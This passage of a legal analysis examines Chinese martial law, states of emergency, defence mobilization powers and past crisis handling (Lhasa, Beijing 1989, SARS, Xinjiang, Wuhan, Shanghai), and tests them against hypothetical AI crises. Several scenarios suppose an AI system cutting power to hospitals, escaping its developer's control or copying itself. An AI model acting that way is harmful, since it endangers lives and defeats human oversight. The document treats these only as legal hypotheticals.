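The choice of area determined who could decide on martial law. Beijing ranks as a province, so martial law across the whole municipality would have required a decision by the NPC Standing Committee. The eight districts contained most of the city's people and the main institutions of the state, but they were only part of Beijing, so the State Council could act alone, and it did. Some members of the Standing Committee tried to call an emergency session to reconsider the order, but had not succeeded by the time the army moved in.

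The State Council's orders gave the place and the starting time and left the specific measures to the regional or municipal government. In Lhasa, the regional government banned demonstrations and strikes, restricted movement and made foreigners leave. In Beijing, the municipal government banned marches, strikes and class boycotts, restricted reporting and authorised police and soldiers to use any means to deal with violations. On the night of 3 June, troops began forcing their way to the centre of Beijing and opened fire, killing at least hundreds of people.

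The orders were lawful in form on a plain reading of the Constitution at the time. Their content shows the danger of making a declaration before a statute defines the resulting powers. Local officials wrote the rules during a political crisis, and no law specified when soldiers could shoot, how long police could hold someone or what the government owed for requisitioned property. The 1996 law later settled all of these points at least in part.

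A technical state of emergency would have a similar problem today. But Article 103 now requires extraordinary measures to have a basis in law or in rules of the Standing Committee, so if an AI system disrupted Hangzhou, the State Council could not properly follow the 1989 model by telling the city to take whatever measures it thought necessary.

### How well martial law fits a technical crisis

The Martial Law is a poor fit for an AI crisis without unrest, because the first part of its trigger is turmoil, a riot or a serious disturbance. An AI system could cut off electricity to several cities and kill thousands of people in hospitals while the public stayed calm. This might be a state of emergency under Article 103, but it would not meet that part of the Martial Law's trigger.

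The Chinese term for "disturbance" (骚乱) refers to public disorder, and almost all the measures in the law are for controlling crowds, streets and suspects. Officials might still argue that the attack itself was a disturbance, but the 2004 constitutional amendment would have had little purpose if martial law already covered technical disasters.

Officials also could not declare a state of emergency and then use individual powers from the Martial Law, because its provisions apply "during the period of martial law" and in the area under martial law. The control of telecommunications in Article 13 would be valuable against an AI system spreading through networks, but officials could use it only if the trigger for martial law was met or the Standing Committee adopted a similar power in separate rules.

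The second route is more plausible. The Standing Committee could borrow the useful parts of the 1996 law, such as communications controls and on-the-spot requisition, and leave out the bans on strikes and the wider detention powers. It would still have to write new provisions on software, because the 1996 law has none on copying or deleting a model, inspecting a developer's code or limiting the use of computing power.

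Martial law would become relevant if the technical failure led to disorder, for example if people in one city started looting shops after a week without electricity or working payments. The State Council could then impose martial law in that city, while a state of emergency covered the wider area because of the attack. Once the looting ended, there would no longer be grounds for martial law, even if the AI system was still running.

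### Whether China needs a separate statute

Chinese lawyers argued for legal limits on emergency power long before SARS. In *论非常时期的依法行政*, Chen Chunlong (1993) accepted that governments need urgent and severe measures during war, unrest, financial crisis or natural disaster, but insisted that governments must still follow the law. One of his examples was ancient Rome, where the Senate could have a dictator appointed with unlimited powers for no more than six months; current Chinese law has no time limit of that kind.

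Jiang Bixin (2004), in *紧急状态与行政法治*, made a similar argument while the Tsinghua group was at work. He thought the law should govern how emergency powers are created and used, because citizens' basic rights are most at risk in a crisis. Liu Hainian, a law professor whom Meng quotes, wanted hearings before a declaration, to prevent unnecessary losses and excessive restrictions. Hearings would be impossible during a two-hour attack, but they could work in a slower crisis or before a state of emergency is extended.

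The practical case for a statute is at least as strong. Officials could prepare to use powers they knew they would have, and companies could plan how to comply. For example, a cloud provider could work out in advance how to preserve evidence while deleting a model. The State Council could also use those powers in a local emergency without waiting for the Standing Committee to write the rules.

The lack of a statute might even discourage leaders from lawfully declaring a state of emergency. If a declaration brings few certain powers but causes great alarm, they have a reason to stretch ordinary measures instead. This may partly explain China's past practice, although political considerations could lead to the same choice.

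The argument against a statute is that the Standing Committee can act when it needs to. Since 2023, the Legislation Law has expressly allowed it to pass a bill after one review in an emergency, instead of the usual three. Even before that change, the Committee could act quickly. On 24 February 2020, early in the COVID-19 epidemic, it adopted a decision banning the trade in and consumption of wild land animals, which took effect the same day.

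Rules written during a crisis can also fit that crisis better. The Tsinghua group had SARS in mind, and a statute from 2004 would probably have covered quarantine in detail but not AI models that copy themselves. If the legislature passed an emergency statute now with detailed powers over today's AI systems, parts of it could be out of date within a few years.

Another objection is that a statute might not restrain anyone important. Holbig argues that some of the 2004 amendments could limit one-party rule, but that their effect would depend on the leadership's political will. The same would be true of an emergency statute. It would probably restrain county officials and police officers, who can be punished for exceeding their powers, more than the leaders who decide on a state of emergency.

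The legislature has shown little recent interest in a separate statute on states of emergency. Caixin's *China Mulls Post-Pandemic Changes to Decade-Old Emergency Response Law* (2020) reported that experts had questioned the legality of blanket lockdowns, and that the legislature responded by planning to amend the ordinary emergency response law. The official record of that revision, which NPC Observer reproduces, covers two and a half years of reviews and contains no reference to a state of emergency or such a statute.

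Legislating quickly during a crisis works well for technical measures, which nobody can fully specify in advance, but much less well for limits on emergency powers. A maximum duration, a list of protected rights and rules on compensation hardly depend on whether the cause is a virus or an AI system, so the Standing Committee could write them now. During a crisis, its members would have a few hours to consider a text that officials had drafted to give themselves more power, and little reason to spend that time on restrictions.

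## National defence mobilization and a state of war

National defence mobilization (国防动员) redirects people, goods and industry from civilian to defence needs when something threatens the state. Unlike a state of emergency, it has a detailed statute, which lets the government take over property, direct production and require people to work. The NPC Standing Committee can order mobilization before any attack. A state of war is a separate condition that mainly follows an armed attack, and its legal effects inside China are much vaguer.

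### The 2026 revision

The current statute is the National Defence Mobilization Law as revised in August 2026, published in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The revision goes back to a 2019 Party decision to reform the mobilization system. In October 2021 the Standing Committee suspended parts of the 2010 law to let the reform go ahead. Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, gives this history in a 26 October interview with China Military Online, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026).

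Article 2 now defines mobilization as the measures the state takes against threats to its sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and development interests, to switch quickly between peace and war and turn economic and social strength into defence strength.

Two other new articles bear on AI. Article 7 calls for a data service system to support mobilization, and Article 8 calls for mobilization forces in "emerging fields", which Xu takes to include cyberspace and artificial intelligence. In the same interview, Li Weihai, who heads the national security school at China University of Political Science and Law, says the revision extends mobilization to data support, the scheduling of computing power (算力调度) and network protection. These are expert interpretations, since neither article mentions AI or computing power, but a military news outlet published them, which suggests how officials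 might interpret the law.

A National Defence Mobilization Commission coordinates mobilization under the Party's leadership. The economic planning agency has set up a department to handle the commission's daily business, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. The newspaper cites an analysis in which the military mobilizes people and the planning agency mobilizes resources. A cloud company would therefore probably deal mostly with civilian officials, even if the military wanted the company's servers.

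### Who can order mobilization

The Constitution lets the Standing Committee decide on general or partial mobilization but sets no conditions for that decision. Article 47 of the National Defence Law and Article 13 of the Mobilization Law both require a threat to the interests listed above. A threat to any one of them is presumably enough, because few foreign threats would endanger all five.

The State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly propose mobilization to the Standing Committee. If it agrees, the President issues a mobilization order, which the Council and the Commission carry out.

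General mobilization covers the whole country and partial mobilization covers part of it, though neither law specifies how small that part can be. The Standing Committee decides on both. The State Council could declare a state of emergency in Shenzhen on its own, but mobilization there would require a Standing Committee decision.

Some effects of partial mobilization might also reach beyond the mobilized area. The April 2026 draft on NPC Observer limits special measures, such as traffic controls, to areas where the state is carrying out mobilization. It does not expressly limit suppliers' duty to put military production first in the same way, so a coastal mobilization could arguably bind a chip company far inland.

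Article 14 of the adopted law provides a faster route. If a protected interest faces a direct threat that needs an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary mobilization measures and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. The article does not require the Standing Committee to confirm the measures and sets no time limit on them.

The State Council cannot declare a nationwide state of emergency, so in a sudden attack on computer systems across China it would have to wait about a day for the Standing Committee to meet. Under Article 14, however, the State Council and the Central Military Commission could use mobilization measures nationwide within hours.

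It is less clear which measures the two bodies could use. Many of the strongest powers, including requisition, apply only "after the state decides to carry out" mobilization, and at that point the Standing Committee has not yet made that decision. But excluding these powers would leave the two bodies with little to use in the situation Article 14 describes. The better reading is probably that they can use these powers temporarily against the direct threat.

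Under Article 19, mobilization ends by the same procedure that started it, once the threat is gone. The article has no provision for a threat that is only under control. Mobilization in response to a foreign state's cyberattack could therefore last long after engineers had repaired the damage.

### Whether "development interests" widened the trigger

The 2020 revision of the National Defence Law added "development interests" (发展利益) to the trigger for mobilization, which had previously listed only sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. The 2010 Mobilization Law listed the same four interests until the Standing Committee added the fifth in 2026, so the two statutes had different triggers for more than five years.

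The addition matters most for attacks that damage the economy without touching China's territory or killing anyone. Suppose a foreign state's malware ruined the production lines at several chip factories, or corrupted the machines in a large computing cluster. Under the old wording, officials would have had to call this a threat to security, which they could have done fairly easily under the National Security Law's broad definition of security. Now they can make the simpler argument that the attack damaged industry, but the new wording probably does not bring in many cases that the old wording excluded.

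The term could also cover more than attacks. For example, foreign export controls that cut off the supply of AI chips could threaten China's development interests, and neither law defines the term narrowly enough to exclude them. But Article 2 limits mobilization to turning economic strength into defence strength, so mobilization would be the wrong instrument if China only wanted to support its chip industry or retaliate in a trade dispute.

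### Requisition of data centres and chips

After a mobilization decision, governments at county level and above can take civilian resources if official stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. The draft defines these resources as the facilities, equipment, sites and other goods that people and organisations own or use for production, services or daily life. A data centre fits this definition well, and so do AI chips in a distributor's warehouse.

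Cloud capacity is harder to classify, as it is under ordinary requisition, but officials could take the servers that provide it. It is also doubtful whether a model's weights count as "goods", because the Chinese word (物资) normally refers to physical things.

The draft allowed only temporary requisition. According to United Daily News, the adopted Article 63 also allows permanent expropriation. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* identifies this as a change from the 2010 law.

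For AI chips, the difference between requisition and expropriation may be smaller than it appears, because chips lose much of their value within a few years. An owner who got them back after a long conflict would recover little of that value.

Under the draft, a military unit that needs property submits a request, and a government at county level or above requisitions the property, registers it and gives the owner a receipt. The draft exempts homes, household necessities and the essential supplies of nurseries, care homes and similar institutions, but not commercial data centres.

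The government can also have the property modified for military use, for instance by rebuilding part of a data centre to run on an isolated network. It must restore the original function before returning the property, and pay fair and reasonable compensation for anything lost or beyond repair and for direct economic losses. A cloud company could probably claim for damaged servers. It would have more trouble claiming for customers permanently lost to competitors, because officials could call that loss indirect. The draft contains no formula for the amount of compensation.

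Requisition by the military does not prove that mobilization has begun, because it can also be for exercises and training. The draft leaves requisition for those purposes to separate rules of the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

### Direction of production and transport

The law imposes duties on industry before a crisis begins. Under Article 47, organisations with assigned tasks in military research, production or repair must stockpile the equipment, materials, technology, data and software they need. They must also form specialist teams and hold regular drills. Article 26 requires respondents to official surveys to provide accurate information about resources that could support mobilization. Officials could presumably use a survey to ask a cloud company how many AI chips it has and where they are.

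Once mobilization starts, Article 49 requires the assigned organisations to deliver military goods on time. Their suppliers must give them priority for energy, equipment, materials, technology, data and software. If a chip company supplied both a missile factory and a phone maker, it would have to fill the factory's order first. Because the article names software and data, a cloud company hosting the factory's design tools would probably have the same duty.

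This is also a stronger basis for ordering AI work than anything in the Emergency Response Law. If a developer had been assigned to build systems for detecting cyberattacks, the government could require it to deliver them. Article 49 does not clearly let officials give such a task to a developer that had none before the crisis.

The state must compensate organisations for direct economic losses caused by their assigned tasks. It is uncertain whether a supplier that failed to meet its civilian customers' orders could also claim, because the compensation clause mentions only those assigned tasks.

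Transport and storage companies with assigned tasks must also give priority to mobilization. The State Council and the Central Military Commission, or a body they authorise, approve the release of strategic materials. The law does not list these materials, so the government's reserves could include AI chips, but the law is not evidence that they do.

### Compulsory service by engineers

The law's term for compulsory civilian work is national defence service (国防勤务). In the draft, this means supporting military operations, preventing or relieving the effects of war, and helping to maintain social order. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must serve, with exemptions for people such as schoolteachers, pregnant women and those too ill to work. United Daily News reports that the adopted law keeps these ages.

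People with special technical skills can be required to serve in specific roles at any age, so a retired 64-year-old network specialist could still be liable for service.

The draft also lists organisations that must serve, including those in telecommunications and cybersecurity, and requires them to form specialist teams in peacetime. It does not name cloud companies or AI developers. A cloud company with a large security business would probably count as a cybersecurity organisation. A small AI laboratory probably would not, although officials could still call on its engineers individually. The individual duty applies to citizens, so it seems to exclude foreign engineers at Chinese companies.

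The military commands the engineers if they help with combat operations, such as defending a military network, and the local government commands them if they repair a city's payment system after an attack. The engineers keep their normal pay, and the state provides benefits if they are injured or killed.

If someone refuses to serve, the government first orders them to comply by a deadline and can then force them to do so. It can also fine a company that refuses to carry out its tasks or stops its staff from serving.

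Engineers can also belong to the military reserve. Xu says the reserve pool now includes technical specialists who are in the militia or have registered for military service. After a mobilization decision, those the military plans to call up cannot leave their place of registration without permission. If they have already left, they must return immediately or wait where they are.

### Control of communications

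Article 73 as adopted allows special measures (特别措施) in the area under mobilization. Officials can control finance, transport, telecommunications, information networks, energy, the media and other sectors, and restrict the movement of people and goods. The draft also allows special working arrangements in companies and ends with a general clause for other measures.

None of this refers to AI, but officials could very likely use their control of information networks to disconnect a data centre or reserve its capacity for military use. They could probably also make a company suspend a public chatbot. Special working arrangements could mean round-the-clock shifts for an AI company's engineers.

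The powers in Article 73 lack the main limit of the Cybersecurity Law, which allows network restrictions only in a specified region. General mobilization would cover the whole country, so Article 73 may be the clearest legal basis in Chinese law for restricting the internet nationwide. The proportionality rule in the National Security Law would still apply, and cutting off every network would be hard to justify if officials could block the attack at a few international gateways.

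In the draft, the State Council and the Central Military Commission decide on special measures, even those covering an entire province. The Standing Committee decides on mobilization itself but does not vote on each measure that follows.

### What a state of war adds

Only the NPC or, between its sessions, the Standing Committee can decide on a state of war. The fast procedure in Article 14 covers only mobilization measures.

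The Standing Committee can declare a state of war only if China comes under armed attack or has a treaty duty of common defence, most obviously under the 1961 treaty with North Korea. The Constitution sets no such condition for the full NPC.

A state of war adds less to the government's economic powers than one might expect, because requisition, compulsory service and control of networks all depend on a mobilization decision, which the Standing Committee would have to make separately. The National Defence Law describes the state of war only in general terms, as concentrating people, materials and money to resist aggression.

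Declaring a state of war may have its most concrete domestic effect on criminal penalties. China's Criminal Law makes it an offence to refuse military requisition in wartime, with up to three years in prison in serious cases. A data centre owner who refused during mobilization alone would mainly face compulsion and fines. However, the criminal penalty may apply even without a declaration, because the Criminal Law's chapter on military offences defines wartime to include periods when troops have received combat missions or come under surprise attack.

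China can also fight without declaring a state of war, as it did against Vietnam in 1979. The lack of a declaration is therefore weak evidence that its forces are not in combat.

An AI-driven cyberattack would have to count as an armed attack before the Standing Committee could rely on that ground. An attack that opened a dam's gates and drowned people downstream could reasonably qualify, but the theft of a company's model weights would not, even if the loss was enormous.

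### Mobilization compared with a state of emergency

A state of emergency and mobilization have different tests and purposes.

| | State of emergency | National defence mobilization |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An especially major incident that ordinary measures cannot control | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests |
| Must an incident have happened? | Yes | No |
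| Aim | To control the harm | To build up defence strength |
| Who decides | NPC Standing Committee, or the State Council for part of a province | NPC Standing Committee, whatever the area |
| Powers | Few defined in advance | Requisition, expropriation, directed production, compulsory service and control of key sectors |
| When it should end | When the threat is under control or gone | When the threat is gone |

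A state of emergency and national defence mobilization can each exist without the other. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally shut down hospitals in several provinces, and ordinary measures could not contain it, the Standing Committee could declare a state of emergency. It would have no good reason to mobilize for defence, because there would be no enemy to prepare against.

The reverse is just as plausible. Chinese engineers might discover that a foreign military had hidden malware in the power grid but not yet used it. With no serious harm so far, officials would struggle to show that an especially major incident had occurred, but the Standing Committee could still order mobilization because of the threat.

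Both regimes could apply if the malware then caused blackouts that ordinary measures could not control. The Standing Committee would have to make a separate decision on each. It might decide on a state of emergency for the provinces without electricity and mobilization for the provinces with the factories and troops.

### Attacks by a foreign state's AI

A serious cyberattack by a foreign state's AI would probably meet the trigger for mobilization. The text requires a threat and does not mention weapons, soldiers or an invasion. An attack that disabled the power grid or the payment system would threaten both national security and development interests. When the first version of the law passed in 2010, the legislative official Sun Zhenping cited "traditional and non-traditional threats" to explain why China needed it, according to SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*.

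Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, goes further and describes mobilization as a response to both "war and non-war emergencies". This is fair, because the system's teams and supplies can also help in disasters. But a formal mobilization order requires a threat to the interests in Article 13, so a non-war emergency alone is not enough.

The difficulty is attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack. Suppose an AI system attacks Chinese banks from rented servers in Singapore, using a model that an American company developed. The servers and the model point to different countries, and the operator could be a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal group that stole the model. The system could also have escaped its developer's control, with nobody directing it.

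Article 13 requires a threat but not a named attacker, and it sets no standard of evidence. The Standing Committee could therefore lawfully order mobilization before investigators had identified an attacker.

In practice, attribution matters because it affects whether mobilization would help. If a hostile state is behind the attack, more attacks may follow, possibly with conventional weapons, so it makes sense to expand military production and call up specialists. A larger army would not help against an escaped program. Control of networks might, but officials could seek similar controls through a state of emergency without having to blame anyone.

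A mistaken mobilization could also be dangerous, because foreign governments would see the President's order and might take it as preparation for war. If China blamed the United States for a criminal group's attack, the United States might raise the readiness of its own forces, and a technical incident could become a military crisis.

The law may give officials a reason to blame a foreign state too early. Mobilization has defined powers and a fast route through the State Council and the Central Military Commission, while a nationwide state of emergency has neither. Leaders who urgently wanted control of data centres across the country would find it legally convenient to describe the attack as foreign. Nothing requires them to publish their evidence, and they could plausibly say that publishing it would expose intelligence sources.

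The risk of a mistake is a reason not to mobilize in the first hours, when attribution is weakest. Under ordinary emergency response, officials can disconnect servers, suspend services and demand logs without knowing who is responsible. Mobilization becomes much easier to justify once they have good evidence that a foreign state was involved and reason to expect further attacks.

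## Why SARS and COVID-19 were handled without a declaration

As of August 2022, China had never declared a constitutional state of emergency, according to NPC Observer's *“State of Emergency” and Enforcement of China’s “Zero-Covid” Policy* (2022). During SARS in 2003, the Xinjiang internet shutdown of 2009–2010, and the COVID-19 lockdowns of Wuhan in 2020 and Shanghai in 2022, the authorities relied on ordinary laws, Party instructions or powers whose legal basis was unclear. They appear never to have explained why they did not declare a state of emergency, but the most likely reason is that they could already do most of what they wanted without one.

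### Four crises

| Crisis | Main measures | Scale and duration | Who gave the orders | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Quarantine, school closures and sealed hospitals | About 5,300 cases in mainland China; strictest measures from April to June | State Council, health ministry and local governments | Infectious disease law, then a new State Council regulation |
| Xinjiang, 2009–2010 | Cuts to internet access, text messages and international calls | More than 20 million people, for about ten months | Regional authorities, probably with central approval | Unclear |
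| Wuhan, 2020 | Closed transport links, then closed residential blocks | About 11 million people, for 76 days | The city's command centre, after instructions from Xi Jinping | The first order cited no law |
| Shanghai, 2022 | Confinement at home, mass testing and central quarantine | About 25 million people, for about two months | City authorities, under national policy | Infectious disease and emergency laws, and city rules based on them |

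China's leaders could not have declared a state of emergency over SARS in 2003, because the Constitution then provided only for martial law. SARS is therefore poor evidence that they avoid such declarations. Beijing closed its schools in late April, sealed off infected hospitals and quarantined about 30,000 people. In May the State Council issued the Regulation on Responses to Public Health Emergencies, which Wang and Chen (2021), in *People's Republic of China*, list among the main rules in force when COVID-19 arrived. China added the state of emergency to its Constitution in March 2004, partly because of SARS.

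The Xinjiang shutdown followed riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, in July 2009 that killed 197 people by the official count. Officials said they had cut the internet to stop the violence from spreading, and they did not fully restore it until May 2010. Martial law was available this time, since the 1996 law covers riots and allows control of telecommunications, but imposing it across the whole region would have required a decision by the NPC Standing Committee.

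The Martial Law allows a response to riots short of martial law, with measures such as traffic controls and searches, and the Cybersecurity Law did not take effect until 2017. Of the four cases, Xinjiang is therefore probably the clearest example of officials using a power that no published law plainly gave them.

Wuhan's epidemic control command centre suspended public transport and outbound flights and trains on 23 January 2020. Around 11 February it also closed off every residential block, and a further notice limited each block to one entrance, with inspectors on duty day and night. *China's Legal Response to Covid-19* (Lex-Atlas: Covid-19) estimates that these orders in practice confined about 11 million people to their apartments. The city reopened on 8 April (Xinmin Weekly, 2020).

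Under the infectious disease law at the time, only the State Council could decide to blockade an epidemic area in a large or medium-sized city. Xi later said that on 22 January he had told Hubei, Wuhan's province, to impose strict controls on people leaving. So the central leadership had clearly approved the lockdown, but an instruction from the Party's leader is not a State Council decision. Wang and Chen add that the authorities never formally declared an epidemic area.

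Hubei moved to a Level I response on 24 January, the day after the lockdown began. China Justice Observer (2020) counted 30 provinces at Level I by 26 January, and Wang and Chen counted 31 by 30 January. Nearly all of mainland China was at Level I within about a week, with no state of emergency anywhere.

The decision to lock down Shanghai was more gradual. Yang (2023) thinks the city's leaders probably included a citywide lockdown among the options they sent to the national leadership. Xi addressed the outbreak at a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, on 17 March 2022. The lockdown began in the east of the city on 28 March and lasted until 1 June. According to a hostile editorial in the Taipei Times (2022), 50,000 police officers accompanied the medical teams that tested 26 million people on a single day in April.

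Shanghai had more law to rely on than Wuhan did. Its legislature adopted a decision on epidemic control on 7 February 2020, citing the infectious disease law, the Emergency Response Law and the 2003 regulation. The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Public Health Emergency Management* in October 2020. Neither the decision nor the regulations could create a state of emergency.

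### The local "wartime" orders

Some local governments used terms that sounded much more drastic than a state of emergency. Zhangwan, a district of about 410,000 people in the Hubei city of Shiyan, imposed "wartime management and control" from midnight on 12 February 2020. The order (translated in Human Rights in China's *Emergency Notice from Zhangwan District on Implementing Districtwide Wartime Management and Control*, 2020) banned residents from entering or leaving their buildings unless they worked in health care, epidemic control or essential supplies. Officials and residents guarded the entrances around the clock, and the police were to detain anyone who forced their way through. The order was to last 14 days in principle.

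The district cited the infectious disease law, the 2003 regulation and the public security punishments law, which covers minor offences. None of these lets a district declare wartime conditions, and under the Constitution only the NPC or its Standing Committee can decide on a state of war. Within a day, *District announces wartime control mode* (Xu, Zhao and Guo, 2020), a report for the state-run Global Times, quoted a Beijing lawyer who said the district had no right to use the term.

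Local governments continued the practice despite the criticism. Caixin's *Hubei Localities Declare ‘Wartime Control’ in Epidemic Fight* (2020) reported similar orders elsewhere in the province that week. Liu Hongyi (2021), in *新型コロナウイルス感染症をめぐる中国政府の対応*, lists 14 of the main cases between February 2020 and January 2021. They include four Beijing districts in June 2020 and all of Yunnan, a province of 48 million people, in September. Yunnan had found infections only in a few people arriving from Myanmar.

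Liu found no common threshold for announcing a "wartime state" and no standard set of measures to go with it. Most announcements after Zhangwan's brought contact tracing and mass testing, with little that resembled wartime control. Governments rarely announced when it had ended. The term was therefore mostly a slogan, although local officials could attach real restrictions to it.

Central leaders tolerated the slogan "wartime state" for almost a year. In July 2020, Vice-Premier Sun Chunlan said that every area and department should enter a wartime state as soon as it confirmed an infection. China Media Project's *China's Political Discourse* (2021) describes several more local declarations in January 2021. On 4 January, Xinhua reported without criticism that Shijiazhuang and a district of Beijing had entered a wartime state. Twelve days later, it published a commentary against abuse of the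 term. According to Liu, local governments then stopped using it.

Liu suggests that local officials overreacted because they could lose their jobs if an outbreak spread, and that the central government tolerated the language because it presented the Party as the people's protector. This is an interpretation, but the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan did both lose their posts in February 2020.

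The "wartime" label lacked legal support, but that did not make every measure under it unlawful. Zhangwan could lawfully isolate the residents of a building only if the infectious disease law allowed it, and the word "wartime" added no authority.

### Whether the lockdowns required a declaration

Chinese jurists objected to the lockdowns early on. In February 2020, Xiaogan, a Hubei city of about five million people, barred all urban residents from going outside. Caixin's *China’s Super-Strict City Lockdowns May Be Illegal* (2020) quoted experts who thought some of the measures were disproportionate and exceeded local governments' powers.

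The best-known objection came from Tong Zhiwei, a constitutional law professor in Shanghai, during the 2022 lockdown. Chinascope's *Law Profession Pointed Out* reports that he had consulted more than 20 other academics. He objected to forcing residents into quarantine centres and to making them hand over their keys so that workers could disinfect their homes. In one widely shared video, officials ordered everyone in a building into quarantine because of a single positive case.

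Tong argued that no law supported such an order and that the Constitution protected people's homes. He also wrote that officials could take such measures only under a state of emergency (The Standard, *Legal challenge to new curbs*). Neither the NPC Standing Committee nor the State Council had declared one, so in his view Shanghai's officials lacked the authority they claimed (South China Morning Post, *China’s harsh zero-Covid measures risk eroding trust in the rule of law*). Censors removed his letter within hours. His social media account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was also suspended (South China Morning Post, *Stop Shanghai’s Covid-prevention excesses, academics urge in online appeal*).

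One explanation is that disease and emergency laws already gave officials these powers. The China Story's *The legal basis of China’s COVID-19 response* describes those laws as fairly complete and deliberately flexible, though it accepts that some orders were legally questionable. Wei told the South China Morning Post that Chinese law gives the state broad authority over health emergencies, but he doubted that local governments would respect the limits on that authority when they had a political duty to control COVID-19.

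Much of the dispute depends on who counted as exposed to the virus. Article 41 of the infectious disease law then in force let a local government isolate people in a place where someone had caught a Class A disease, the most dangerous category. The State Council had put COVID-19 under Class A controls in January 2020, so Shanghai's officials could argue that a whole building was such a place. *Shanghai disease control officer lays down law defending quarantine measures* (2022), a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, quotes a city official as saying that people who shared kitchens or bathrooms with an infected person were close contacts.

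That argument works fairly well for an old building with shared kitchens. It is much weaker for a modern tower where the infected person lived 20 floors away, and weaker still for entering the home of someone who had tested negative.

Tong was therefore probably right that some of the measures were unlawful, but a declaration alone might not have made them lawful. If no law let officials take a resident's keys, the Standing Committee would also have had to write a rule allowing it.

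### Fines for disobedience

A related dispute concerned punishment. During the epidemic, the police often used Article 50 of the public security punishments law against people who refused tests or ignored isolation orders. The article allowed fines of up to 500 yuan or up to ten days' detention for disobeying government orders issued in a "state of emergency" (紧急状态), the same term as in the Constitution.

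NPC Observer finds the evidence stronger for reading Article 50 as referring to a constitutional state of emergency. The State Council proposed the article in October 2004, months after the term entered the Constitution, and a 2005 commentary by the legislature's legal staff linked the article to the constitutional term. On this reading, the police could not lawfully use Article 50 during COVID-19.

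Other scholars read the term more broadly. They argue that Article 50 was meant to enforce the abandoned state of emergency bill, which was being prepared at the same time. When the bill became the Emergency Response Law, they say, its states of emergency became ordinary response levels, so Article 50 should apply to those levels. Nobody has published a draft of the bill, so outsiders cannot check this argument.

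The authorities adopted the broad reading. In February 2020, the Supreme People's Court and other national bodies endorsed the use of Article 50 against people who obstructed epidemic control. A study that NPC Observer cites examined almost 1,900 police decisions from 2013 to early 2020 and found that the police had already treated typhoon warnings, smog and fire bans as states of emergency. In 2019, a court in Sichuan upheld ten days' detention for a woman who had burned mulberry branches near a forest, and explained that the term "state of emergency" was not limited to national declarations.

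A police notice or court judgment from this period that refers to a "state of emergency" is therefore not evidence that one was declared. This debate concerns the version of the public security punishments law that applied during the epidemic, before the Standing Committee overhauled it in June 2025.

### Which statute governed COVID-19

According to Cao Yanlin (曹艳林), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, local governments also struggled at first to decide which ordinary law to use, the Emergency Response Law or the infectious disease law. They later relied mainly on the infectious disease law.

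The local orders reflect the confusion. Shanghai's decision cited both the infectious disease law and the Emergency Response Law, but Zhangwan's notice, issued five days later, cited the first and not the second. The choice could affect who had the power to act. Under the infectious disease law, only the State Council could blockade a large city, while the Emergency Response Law gave general powers over dangerous places to whichever government was leading the response.

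The institutions did not fit the law well either. The Emergency Response Law provided for a national command under the State Council. Instead, Premier Li Keqiang headed a "central leading group" that answered to the Politburo Standing Committee. Wang and Chen say this openly ignored the law. Local command centres also combined Party and government leaders. In Hubei, the provincial Party secretary and the governor jointly headed the command centre, according to Xinmin Weekly.

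Many local legislatures passed resolutions giving their governments more powers. The NPC Standing Committee's legal staff later reviewed and approved the practice, provided the resulting measures did not conflict with national law. This strengthened local governments' position, but it did not settle which measures conflicted with national law.

### What the 2024 and 2025 laws changed

Article 2 of the revised Emergency Response Law gives the infectious disease law priority in a health emergency. Under Article 2 of the Public Health Emergency Response Law, which took effect on 1 November 2025, officials first apply any special rules on major epidemics in the infectious disease law, then the new law, and finally the Emergency Response Law.

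The 2025 law also addresses the slow early response in Wuhan. Hospitals and their staff must report an actual or possible health emergency within two hours through an online system, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). People who report a suspected emergency face no legal liability if it turns out not to be one.

Other changes brought the law closer to what officials had done during the epidemic. Article 4 of the revised Emergency Response Law says that Party committees lead and governments take responsibility. This makes it harder to argue that a Party-led command is outside the legal system, although the article does not specify what such a command can order. Article 73 now covers movement restrictions and closed management, two of the most disputed measures.

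The Standing Committee also revised the law on border health in June 2024. Changhao explains that the State Council can now close ports of entry or parts of the border during a major outbreak and take "other necessary" measures. Legislators deleted a longer list that included bans on travellers from particular countries, but he doubts they meant to deny the State Council those powers.

The revisions also require officials to try to avoid harm to third parties and to give priority to groups such as children, elderly people and those who urgently need medical care. In March 2022, a Shanghai nurse who needed such care died of asthma after her own hospital turned her away because of epidemic controls.

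These changes make a declaration less likely in another epidemic, because the legislature has added powers to the ordinary laws, and a state of emergency can be declared only if those powers are insufficient.

### Possible reasons for avoiding a declaration

Wang and Chen call the lack of a declaration "puzzling", because many other countries declared emergencies promptly. There is no official explanation, so every account of the motive is an inference. The facts behind three possible reasons (ordinary powers, Party command and the missing statute) are well documented, but the other two (outside signals and the memory of 1989) are mostly conjecture.

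The simplest explanation is that officials already had broad ordinary powers. They closed cities, tested whole populations and detained people who disobeyed, all without a declaration. The government also had a legal argument for not declaring an emergency. Once Wuhan had suppressed its outbreak, the government could say that ordinary measures had worked and that the test for a state of emergency had never been met. But this argument is partly circular, because it treats measures of doubtful legality as ordinary ones.

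Party command made a declaration even less useful. Xi could instruct Hubei directly, and the central leading group could coordinate ministries and provinces, so the leadership did not need new legal authority to make officials obey. A declaration would have required a public decision by a state body and a defined area, neither of which Party instructions needed. Wang and Chen think the Party's involvement also prevented people from challenging the command centres' orders in court. Nobody has shown that leaders compared the two routes this way, but Party command and the broad ordinary powers together best explain why neither outbreak led to a declaration.

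The missing statute probably contributed. Without it, a declaration had no detailed procedure, as Wang and Chen point out, and brought few defined powers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Standing Committee could have declared a state of emergency and adopted rules for it when it met on 24 February 2020, a month into the Wuhan lockdown, and postponed the annual session of the NPC.

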